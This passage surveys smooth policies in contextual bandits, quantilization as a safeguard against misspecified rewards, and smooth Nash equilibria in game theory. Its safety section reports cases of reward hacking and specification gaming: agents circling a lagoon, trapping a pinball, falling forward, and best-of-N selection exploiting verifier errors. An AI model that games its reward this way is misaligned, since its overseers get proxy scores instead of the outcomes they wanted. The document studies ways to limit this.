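| Price | 108–110 | 70.2–70.5 | 66.1–66.3 |
| Wis | 172–174 | 138–139 | 136.2–136.6 |
| Zur | 24–26 | 24.3–24.4 | 25.4–25.5 |

The linear version reduced the loss by about 12% on Fri and 35% on Price, with reductions in between on Cpu and Wis. The results on Zur were about equal. Zhu and Mineiro followed the earlier study's protocol, tuning the settings for each dataset with hindsight and basing the intervals on a single run, so the figures show how well each method can perform when well tuned.

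SmoothIGW's gains over CATS may not come from the exploration method alone. CATS chooses actions through a tree of classifiers, while SmoothIGW used a model in which the predicted loss rises steadily with distance from one best action. The true loss in these datasets has that shape by construction, which gave SmoothIGW's model an advantage. The losses are also Lipschitz, so the second test contains no needles and provides little evidence about performance on the irregular losses that motivated the smooth standard.

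### Later work

Researchers have since continued to use both the quantile and the smooth standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Quantile Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Gong and Sellke, 2023) studies how many tries a learner needs to find a single action whose reward is close to that of the top share of actions. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Pilliat, 2025) considers rewards with no upper limit, for which the distance to the best action may be undefined. The learner instead tries to recommend an action with as high an expected reward as possible.

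*Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* keeps smooth regret as its standard and changes how the learner samples, so that others can reuse the learner's records to evaluate new policies.

The largest advance on SmoothIGW replaces its regression method, which must update after every round and predict well on any sequence of data. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) instead uses ordinary regression on a fixed batch of data, which is easier to implement and has better-understood guarantees. The paper's algorithm, Smoothed-OE2D, works in stages that double in length and fits a new model only at the start of each stage. A million rounds take about 20 fits, or fewer if the learner knows the number of rounds in advance. The regret is of order √(T·log|F|/σ) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for SmoothIGW, and the two algorithms performed comparably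 in the paper's experiments. Smoothed-OE2D also restricts the learner to σ-smooth policies, so the learner obeys the same cap as the policies it is compared with.

The main condition, which SmoothIGW does not require, is that the situations are independent draws from one distribution. Qin and Zhang relax this by letting the distribution change over time, as long as its density ratio to some fixed distribution never exceeds A. The regret bound then grows by a factor of A^(3/2). This limit on the ratio is also a smoothness bound, applied to the situations instead of the actions. They also allow an adversary to corrupt the observed rewards in up to C rounds, which replaces log|F| in the bound with roughly C + log|F|.

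Zhu and Mineiro ended their paper by asking for the strongest standard that still permits regret of order √T with any number of actions, and speculated that one stronger than smooth regret might exist. Qin and Zhang's analysis can help examine candidates because it applies to any set of comparison policies. The regret depends on whether a single distribution over actions can have nearly the same estimated reward as the best policy in the set while still yielding enough data to evaluate all the others. For σ-smooth policies, the resulting term in the regret bound is 1/(σγ) per round, half of Zhu and Mineiro's bound on the decision-estimation coefficient.

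## The case for smooth policies as a safety limit when the reward may be wrong

The cap can also apply to an agent's own choices, to limit the damage if its reward is wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. She was concerned with powerful agents whose designers cannot write down everything they care about, so that the agents work with a proxy reward that differs from the true one. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with a reward that ignores the damage from causing a crash.

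### How maximising finds the errors

A proxy reward can be right about nearly every action and still mislead a maximiser. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a generator that answers a prompt with one of three outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
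| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and it is positively correlated with acceptability under the base distribution. But the rare third output has the highest proxy reward and the lowest acceptability. The base distribution has an average acceptability of 0.743, while the maximiser always returns the third output and gets 0.4. A 0.5-smooth policy can give the third output a probability of at most 0.04. The 0.5-smooth policy with the highest average proxy reward gives the remaining 0.96 to the first output, for an average acceptability of 0.88. At σ = 0.1, the smooth policy with the highest average proxy reward has an average acceptability of 0.80, and below about σ = 0.064 it does worse than the base distribution.

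Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that random choice would gain nothing if such errors were scattered at random. In their examples, however, the errors coincide with the states the agent prefers. In one, a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so they expect that an agent willing to give up about a fifth of the score could choose at random from many winning policies.

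More capable agents may make the problem worse. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. In their simplest case, each outcome has a small probability of being safe, and the agent can attain only a random few, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A capable agent finds the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome among whichever ones turn out to be attainable. If 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, then by their theorem the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

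The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards and reaches a similar conclusion. In this model a random policy is fairly safe, and Marklund and colleagues prove that some restraint can do better than the best policy chosen without any information. Their restraint is a penalty for moving away from a base distribution, not a cap. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how a designer could find them or how large the gain would be.

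### The quantilizer

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples from the top share q in proportion to their base probabilities. With σ = q, this is the σ-smooth policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which equals the top-σ average. At σ = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As σ shrinks to zero, it approaches always taking the action with the highest proxy reward among those the base ever takes.

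Taylor suggests one base that weights each possible action by how likely a person is to take it. To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, a program could draw 1,000 actions from this base, rank them by proxy reward and pick one of the best 100 at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The picked apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked it.

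MIRI describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, or accepting any action that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing is that the agent might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. The cap limits this risk if building a maximiser is rare under the base distribution. If people would hand control to a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000, however much proxy reward it would gain.

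### Taylor's guarantee and its optimality

Let U(a) be the proxy reward of an action and c(a) its hidden harm, so that the true reward is U(a) − c(a). Suppose c is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. No σ-smooth policy can multiply the expected harm by more than 1/σ, so the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

(top-σ average of U) − k/σ.

Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee on harm has a higher proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a policy p gives some action a* a probability above μ(a*)/σ, the hidden harm c could be k/μ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The expected harm would then be k under the base but k·p(a*)/μ(a*) under p, which is more than k/σ. Therefore, only σ-smooth policies keep the expected harm within 1/σ times the base's for every possible c, and the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward among them.

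The argument extends to a comparison of all policies by their guaranteed true reward. Let R be the largest density ratio of a policy p. In the worst case, all the harm falls on the action where the ratio equals R, and the expected harm under p is R·k. The policy therefore guarantees

E_p[U] − R·k,

where E_p is the average over actions drawn from p. The quantilizer with σ = 1/R has the same worst-case harm and at least as much proxy reward. So whichever policy the designer starts with, some quantilizer guarantees at least as much, and only the choice of σ remains. A policy that ever takes an action outside the base distribution has an infinite R and no guarantee at all, because harm from that action doesn't count towards k. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, the agent should act only when the best quantilizer guarantees more than 0.

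A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Keeping an agent close to a safe policy is a common idea, and developers already train language models with a penalty for moving away from a base model. The theorem identifies a situation that calls for a cap in particular, where the designer can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the costs except that they are never negative.

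### The best σ

A smaller σ raises the proxy reward and also raises the limit on harm. Suppose the proxy reward is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. The top share σ then has rewards between 1 − σ and 1, with an average of 1 − σ/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − σ/2 − k/σ.

The derivative of the guaranteed value with respect to σ is −1/2 + k/σ², which is zero at σ = √(2k). There, σ/2 and k/σ both equal √(2k)/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best σ is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.90. k is 0.005 if, for example, one action in 200 does hidden damage of 1, which equals the full range of the proxy reward.

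| σ | Proxy reward, 1 − σ/2 | Most expected harm, 0.005/σ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.250 | 0.740 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

Doubling or halving σ from its best value lowers the guarantee by only 0.025, but at σ = 0.01 the guarantee is no better than for imitation. The improvement over imitation at the best σ is ½(1 − √(2k))², which is about 0.4 here and falls to zero at k = 0.5. The guaranteed value is also zero at k = 0.5, no better than doing nothing.

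The best σ depends on the distribution of proxy reward. The guarantee equals the total proxy reward of the top share of actions minus the constant k, all divided by σ. Including a few more actions raises the guarantee as long as their proxy reward is above its current value. The best cutoff is therefore where the proxy reward of the last action included equals the guarantee. In the example, both are 0.90.

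Suppose 20% of actions have a proxy reward of 1 and the rest have 0, again with k = 0.005. The best σ is 0.2, which guarantees 0.975, because concentrating further adds harm without adding reward. If instead 1% of actions have a proxy reward of 1 and the rest have 0.6, choosing only from the top 1% guarantees 0.5, while imitating the base guarantees 0.599, so the best policy is to imitate the base and ignore the proxy.

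Everitt and colleagues found a similar square-root rule for an agent that can settle in any state. A small share ε of the states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is false. The agent explores every state, picks at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √ε, and stays there. If high rewards are common enough, its average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √ε)². With 0.1% of the states corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas agents that maximise can lose nearly all the available reward under the same conditions.

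For comparison, √(2k) is about 0.045 at k = 0.001. The bound from Everitt's group is slightly higher because the proof uses only the threshold reward for each sound state, rather than the higher average among the chosen states.

### What the designer has to know

To choose σ, the designer needs to know how the proxy reward is distributed under the base, especially near the top, and needs an upper bound on k. The designer can estimate the distribution by sampling actions from the base and computing their proxy rewards. The bound on k is harder to find, because k measures what the proxy leaves out.

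Underestimating k is riskier than overestimating it. In the uniform example, a designer who believes that k is 0.005 sets σ = 0.1. If k is really 0.05, the guaranteed value is 0.45, whereas σ = 0.32 would have guaranteed 0.68. If k is really 0.0005, the guaranteed value is 0.945, close to the best possible guarantee of 0.968.

The designer has to make some assumption of this kind. Everitt and his co-authors proved that if any reward could be false in any way, no agent could cut the worst-case regret below half of its maximum. Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

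Jeremy Gillen has proposed setting σ from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a learned predictor's average error on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to hold some labelled cases out of training and measure the error on them. Taylor had already shown that a limit on the average gap between proxy and true reward under the base is enough to determine the best quantilizer.

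Gillen starts from a model that gives a probability distribution over each policy's true reward. The bound applies to the model's average log loss, which is high when the model gave the actual reward a low probability. Once the loss is shifted to be non-negative, a capped policy can multiply its average by at most 1/σ, as with hidden harm. The agent then chooses the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case consistent with this limit. This distribution is often an ordinary quantilizer. If the highest reward estimates are too noisy, the agent also leaves out some of the policies that have them.

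A simpler calculation shows roughly how much evidence a small σ requires. Suppose harm is always between 0 and 1, and reviewers find no harm in n actions drawn from the base. If k were above ln(100)/n, the chance of this result would be below 1%. With the uniform proxy, the designer then needs the following.

| Desired σ | Largest allowed k | Clean reviews for 99% confidence | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
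| 0.1 | 0.005 | 920 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 92,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 9.2 million | 0.999 |

Every tenfold reduction in σ requires a hundred times as many reviews. Gillen accepts that his method would severely limit an agent's capabilities until designers have much better ways of learning what people value.

The numbers in the table also hold only if the size of any single harm is limited. If one action in a million does damage of 1,000,000, then k is 1 and no quantilizer in the example has a positive guarantee, but 920 reviews would miss that action 99.9% of the time. Sampling can't rule out rare catastrophes, so the designer needs some other reason to believe that the base distribution avoids them. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise harm, and Gillen lists outcomes that people can't evaluate among the main open problems.

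Harm can also depend on how others respond to the agent. *Embedded Agency* describes cases in which other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy, and notes that these adversaries may not appear until the optimisation is powerful enough. An average measured under the base distribution would not include the harm they cause. Taylor's theorem still holds for any fixed c, but the designer would be using the wrong k.

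### When the proxy also misses benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. The paper defines the implicit reward, I, as the true reward minus the proxy reward, so I is negative for hidden harm and positive for hidden benefit. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the average of I over this distribution is at least −k. The best policy then depends on how large hidden harms and benefits can be.

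If no hidden benefit exceeds c, the quantity c − I is never negative, and its average under the base is at most k + c. A σ-smooth policy can raise this average to at most (k + c)/σ, so a quantilizer guarantees

(top-σ average of U) + c − (k + c)/σ.

Quantilizing with the right σ is still optimal, but possible benefits weaken the guarantee in much the same way as additional harm would. With the uniform proxy, the best σ is √(2(k + c)), as long as this is at most 1. For k = 0.005, increasing c from 0 to 0.1 raises the best σ from 0.1 to 0.46 and lowers the guaranteed value from 0.90 to 0.64. Once k + c reaches 0.5, the best quantilizer has σ = 1, which means it just imitates.

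Now suppose that harm can't exceed c but benefits have no upper limit. A quantilizer with σ below 1 leaves some actions out. In the worst case, every action it takes does the full harm c, while large benefits from the omitted actions keep the average effect under the base above −k. The cap then provides no protection, so the quantilizer guarantees only its proxy reward minus c. The maximiser has the same worst-case harm and a higher proxy reward. Imitation guarantees the average proxy reward minus k.

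Carey proves that in this case either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. The proof splits any policy into a share λ of pure imitation and a remainder that leaves out at least one action. The policy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the maximiser's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The theorem as printed puts every policy's guarantee below both, which is stronger than what the proof establishes, but the conclusion about quantilizers still holds.

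When harms and benefits are both unlimited, the only safe policy is one that copies the base policy exactly. Any other policy takes some action more often than the base policy does and another less often. The first action could have a large hidden harm, and the second a hidden benefit that exactly offsets it in expectation under the base policy. The new policy would then incur more of the harm and get less of the benefit, and its expected loss would grow without limit as the harm and benefit grew.

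The next table gives the guaranteed value in each case for a uniform proxy over a continuous range of actions, with k = 0.005.

| Implicit reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 0.495 | 0.90 | None |
| At most 0.1 | 0.495 | 0 | None |
| At least −0.2, no upper limit | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| At least −0.6, no upper limit | 0.495 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| No limit either way | 0.495 | None | None |

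The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee drops from 0.90 to 0 when hidden benefits of only 0.1 become possible, so a designer who isn't sure that the proxy never underrates an action should choose a much larger σ. The assumption that it never does is easier to defend for narrow tasks, where the proxy measures the useful output and only side effects are missing. It is much harder to defend for an agent with broad freedom to act, because ordinary actions can have distant consequences that are very good or very bad. These may cancel out when people act as usual, but not when an agent selects among the same actions by a different standard. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper listed this as a weakness of quantilizers.

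### Tests of quantilizers

In 2017, Everitt's group tested a quantilizing agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The group compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximise the observed reward. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps, and the quantilizing agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column below gives the expected average true reward if the agent chooses evenly among the tiles above the threshold.

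| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilizing agent, range over three thresholds | Expected from an even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt tile stayed there. With two or four goal tiles, the averages were close to what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, the average was lower than that, and the agent's definition doesn't explain why.

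In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers in three games, using human demonstrations. For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared these with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
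|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The true reward was for finishing quickly in Mountain Car and for staying upright while moving forward in Hopper. In Video Pinball it was the score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between the bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but it beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. In the other two games, imitation, which ignores the proxy reward, did slightly better.

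The results also don't match the theory, because the quantilizers did best in Hopper, which had no guarantee. Only Video Pinball had one, because its implicit reward is never positive. One likely reason for the mismatch is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward, so the trained networks were probably poor approximations of quantilizers. In Hopper, the people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the selected demonstrations had higher true reward.

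The Hopper networks did not sample their movements either, but used the average of the predicted movements at each joint. Such a policy need not obey the cap, so its success supports learning from the best demonstrations more than it supports the cap. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with two layers of 20 units in both Mountain Car and Hopper.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a more recent test of a related method, on models that turn images and instructions into actions. Best-of-N draws N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, here from a verifier that rates safety and task progress. As N grew, the method increasingly chose candidates whose scores were too high, as Taylor's argument would predict. With 75 candidates, the experimenters also tried choosing at random, with higher-scoring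 candidates more likely to be chosen. They tested four degrees of randomness on 60 cases, ten times each. Choosing at random helped modestly, but no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error.

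## The case for smooth strategies as a model of play in games

In a game, each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, and game theorists call a player's policy a strategy. Daskalakis and colleagues apply the cap to the alternatives a player might switch to. In their smooth Nash equilibrium, each player does at least as well as the best σ-smooth strategy would do against the others. This condition is weaker than that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a smooth equilibrium can be much easier to compute.

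### Nash equilibrium and the difficulty of finding one

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who favoured one side would give the opponent an advantage, so in the only equilibrium both players show each side half the time. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

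Computer scientists measure the difficulty against a puzzle called End-of-Line. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines it with two circuits that act on labels of r bits. One circuit gives the label after a given label and the other gives the label before it, so the labels form lines and loops. The solver knows one end of a line and must find another end, or a place where the circuits contradict each other. The line must end, but it may have up to 2^r steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

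PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to this puzzle in polynomial time. One is finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If ε shrinks like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions per player, this problem is as hard as any in PPAD, even with two players.

The search is easier when ε is fixed. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about log(n)/ε² actions. Trying all sets of this size takes time n^(O(log n/ε²)), which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) proved that no algorithm can reduce this exponent by a fixed power when ε shrinks with n but stays well above 1/√n.

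That result rests on two conjectures. The first, PCP for PPAD, is that a related problem stays hard even if some players are allowed to be out of equilibrium. OpenAI reported a proof of this conjecture in a 2026 preprint. The second, ETH for PPAD, is that solving End-of-Line takes time exponential in the size of the circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, under ETH for PPAD, allowing a large error doesn't make the problem easy in general. For every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium. For two players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of about 0.31.

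The original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3SAT, was disproved in October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published take time 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) on a formula with n variables, which reduces the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor. Deng and colleagues point out that ETH for PPAD allows savings of that size, so the new algorithms don't contradict it.

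### The weak and strong versions

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a weak ε-approximate σ-smooth Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching to a σ-smooth strategy. It is a strong one if every player's own strategy is also σ-smooth. At σ = 1/n, both versions are the same as ordinary Nash equilibrium. At σ = 1, the only σ-smooth strategy is the uniform one, so uniform play by everyone is an equilibrium of every game.

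Suppose a single player has ten actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, and σ = 0.2. The cap is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so the best smooth strategy earns 0.5. Any strategy that puts at least half its weight on the good action satisfies the weak version. The strong version also limits that weight to at most half, so it must be exactly half. The player may split the other half among the bad actions in any way. An ordinary Nash equilibrium puts all the weight on the good action.

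Under the weaker standard, a player can miss large gains. Suppose two players each have ten actions, and both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If one always plays the first action and the other plays it half the time, both earn 0.5 on average. The second player could earn 1 by always playing the first action, but the pair is still a weak 0.2-smooth equilibrium because that strategy isn't 0.2-smooth.

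Every Nash equilibrium is also a weak smooth equilibrium, so a weak one always exists. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a strong one exists using a 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen. The theorem covers games in which each player picks a point from a closed, bounded and convex set and has a payoff that is concave in that choice. The σ-smooth strategies form such a set, and expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so the theorem applies.

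Correlated equilibrium is an older alternative to smooth equilibrium. Algorithms can also find one in polynomial time, at least when the game is given as a table of payoffs. It requires a mediator who sends each player a private signal, whereas players in a smooth equilibrium act independently. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that correlated equilibria are as hard to approximate as Nash equilibria when players choose from general polytopes.

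### Why a few actions are enough

The fast algorithms rely on the existence of an approximate smooth equilibrium in which each player uses only about m·log(m/σ)/ε² actions, where m is the number of players. The proof starts from an exact smooth equilibrium and replaces each player's strategy with a uniform choice among k actions drawn from that strategy. This changes the expected payoff of each action i by a random error Uᵢ, typically of size √(m/k) or less.

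The new strategies are close to an equilibrium if these errors don't make any alternative look much better or worse. For an ordinary Nash equilibrium, every single action is an alternative, so the largest of n errors has to be small. This is why log(n) appears in the older result. In the smooth version, only the average error under a σ-smooth strategy w has to be small. For any positive λ,

exp(λ·Σ wᵢUᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ·exp(λUᵢ) ≤ (1/σ) × the uniform average of exp(λUᵢ).

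The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second is the inequality that limits hidden harm under a smooth policy, applied here to exp(λUᵢ), which is never negative. The right-hand side doesn't depend on w, so it covers all smooth strategies at once, and its expected value is at most exp(λ²m/(2k))/σ. With the best choice of λ, the average error is at most

√(2m·ln(1/(δσ))/k)

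with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of actions has dropped out, and 1/σ has taken its place. For two players with σ = ε = 0.1, the formula m·log(m/σ)/ε² gives about 600 actions each, however many there are in total. For an ordinary Nash equilibrium with a million actions, setting σ = 1/n gives about 2,900.

An algorithm that doesn't know the equilibrium can still draw actions uniformly. Because the strategies in a strong equilibrium are smooth, a large enough uniform sample will probably contain the required draws. For the same two players and a 1% failure rate, this takes a shortlist of roughly 74,000 actions for each player, again ignoring constants.

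### Algorithms for each version

For the weak version, Daskalakis and colleagues give a randomised algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on n.

1. It draws a shortlist of actions for each player.
2. It draws a separate uniform sample of each player's actions, for estimating how much the player could gain by switching.
3. It goes through all combinations of strategies that use only shortlisted actions, with probabilities in multiples of a fixed fraction.
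4. For each combination, it compares every player's payoff with the average payoff of the best σ share of that player's sample.
5. It returns the first combination in which no player appears to gain more than ε/2.

When m, σ, ε and the failure rate are fixed, the algorithm runs in constant time and reads a constant number of payoffs. By comparison, any algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game has to read nearly n² payoffs when ε is small.

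The theorem is evidence about how difficulty grows with the number of actions, but its constants are too large for it to be a practical method. For two players with σ = ε = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, the bound on payoffs read is about 10^16, even with its hidden constant set to 1, while a game with a million actions per player has only two trillion payoffs. Under the same assumptions, the bound on running time is a number with about 9,000 digits.

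A deterministic algorithm must look at a constant fraction of the actions. Suppose there is only one player, and the algorithm looks at half of the actions and finds that they all pay 0. Whatever strategy it returns, a quarter of all actions could pay 1, and these could be the unseen actions to which the strategy gives the least probability. The strategy would then earn at most 0.5, while a 0.25-smooth strategy could earn 1. A deterministic algorithm can still solve the weak version in polynomial time by trying all small sets of actions.

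The strong version takes more work, because a strategy that uses a few hundred of a million actions isn't smooth. For two players, the algorithm first finds a weak equilibrium on a small set of actions. It then uses linear programming to look for a pair of σ-smooth strategies with nearly the same payoffs against every smooth alternative. Any such pair is a strong approximate equilibrium. If there is none, the algorithm tries the next weak equilibrium. At least one weak equilibrium must lead to such a pair, because a sample from an exact strong equilibrium is a weak approximate equilibrium, and the strong equilibrium solves the linear program. A longer version of the argument extends the algorithm to any number of players, with running time n^(O(m⁴·log(m/σ)/ε²)), which is polynomial in n when the other quantities are fixed.

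Even a randomized algorithm cannot run in constant time here. Suppose σ = 0.25 and a separate coin flip fixes each action's payoff at 0 or 1. An algorithm that looks at an eighth of the actions can put at most half its probability on them, since each has a cap of 4/n. The rest goes to unseen actions, about half of which pay 0, so the strategy loses about a quarter of the available payoff. But a player needs only one action to make a move, and it remains open whether an algorithm can draw one from a strong equilibrium without looking at a constant share of the actions.

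In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, efficient methods already exist for finding ordinary Nash equilibria. Two learners who repeatedly adjust their strategies get within ε of equilibrium in about log(n)/ε² rounds, where n is the number of actions. With the cap, this falls to about log(1/σ)/ε². For a million actions and σ = 0.1, the cap reduces the number of rounds by a factor of six, a much smaller difference than in general games.

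### Where the hardness returns

The fast algorithms need both σ and ε to stay fixed as n grows. The table shows the results for a fixed number of players, where c is any constant between 0 and 1.

| σ | ε | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Constant time, with randomness | Polynomial time |
| Fixed, at most 1/6 | n^(−c) | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| n^(−c) | Fixed and small | More than polynomial time, under ETH for PPAD | More than polynomial time, under ETH for PPAD |
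| n^(−c) | n^(−c) | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

The proof for shrinking σ works by copying actions. Suppose a game has 1,000 actions per player, and making 1,000 copies of each gives a larger game with a million. At σ = 0.001, which is one over the square root of a million, the cap on each copy is also 0.001. The 1,000 copies of an original action can therefore have a total probability of 1, so the cap doesn't limit the original actions. A smooth equilibrium of the large game thus gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the small one, and an algorithm that quickly found the smooth equilibrium would also quickly find the Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues state ETH for PPAD without its allowance for logarithmic factors. They build on a lower bound from Aviad Rubinstein, who, according to Deng and colleagues, included that allowance.

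Shrinking ε requires a different argument because σ stays fixed. The argument uses a larger version of matching pennies, in which each player's actions form K pairs. When both players choose from the same pair, one wins 2K³ and the other loses 2K³. Extra payoffs between 0 and 1 encode a hard problem. The large stakes force both players to spread their probability over the pairs, so that no action gets probability more than 2/K.

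In these games, the players already randomise so much that a cap makes little difference. Suppose a player could gain g by switching entirely to some action. Moving only a 1/K share of the probability there would gain g/K and leave no action with more than 3/K, which is within the cap if σ is at most 1/6. A smooth equilibrium with error ε is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium with error at most Kε, and finding a Nash equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard when the error is small enough.

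Even with σ and ε fixed, the number of payoffs an algorithm must read grows exponentially with the number of players, m.

### Noisy choice and trembling hands

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, also describes players who don't always take the best action. Each player estimates the payoff of each action with some random error, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In the most common form, the logit, the probability of an action with expected payoff u is proportional to exp(λu), where a larger λ means smaller errors.

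With payoffs between 0 and 1, a logit response makes no action more than e^λ times as likely as another. Each action's probability is therefore at most e^λ/n, so the response is σ-smooth for σ = e^(−λ). Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that the best smooth strategy at this σ earns at least as much as the logit response. In the ten-action example, σ = 0.2 corresponds to λ = ln 5, or about 1.6. The logit player then gives the good action five times the weight of each bad one and takes it with probability 5/14, or about 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the best smooth strategy.

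They also prove that strong smooth equilibrium is not a special case of quantal response with independent errors. For any error distribution, the two concepts disagree in some one-player game. If the errors are small, the quantal-response player puts more than the cap on a single good action. If they are large, the player sometimes takes a bad action even when there are enough good ones to fill the cap, which never happens in a strong smooth equilibrium. But the guaranteed difference is only of order 1/n, where n is the number of actions, so the two may be hard to tell apart when n is large.

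Trembling-hand perfection rules out Nash equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. It gives each action a minimum probability, then shrinks that minimum to zero. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if each might choose A by accident, A is the better choice, so trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium.

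The weak smooth version doesn't exclude it, since no smooth strategy gains anything against an opponent who always plays B, but the strong version can. At σ = 0.8, the cap is 0.625, so each player chooses A at least 37.5% of the time, and both then do best to choose A as often as the cap allows. This works because, with only two actions, limiting the probability of one sets a minimum for the other. With more actions, the cap doesn't guarantee a minimum for each action. In the ten-action example, a player can ignore eight actions completely.

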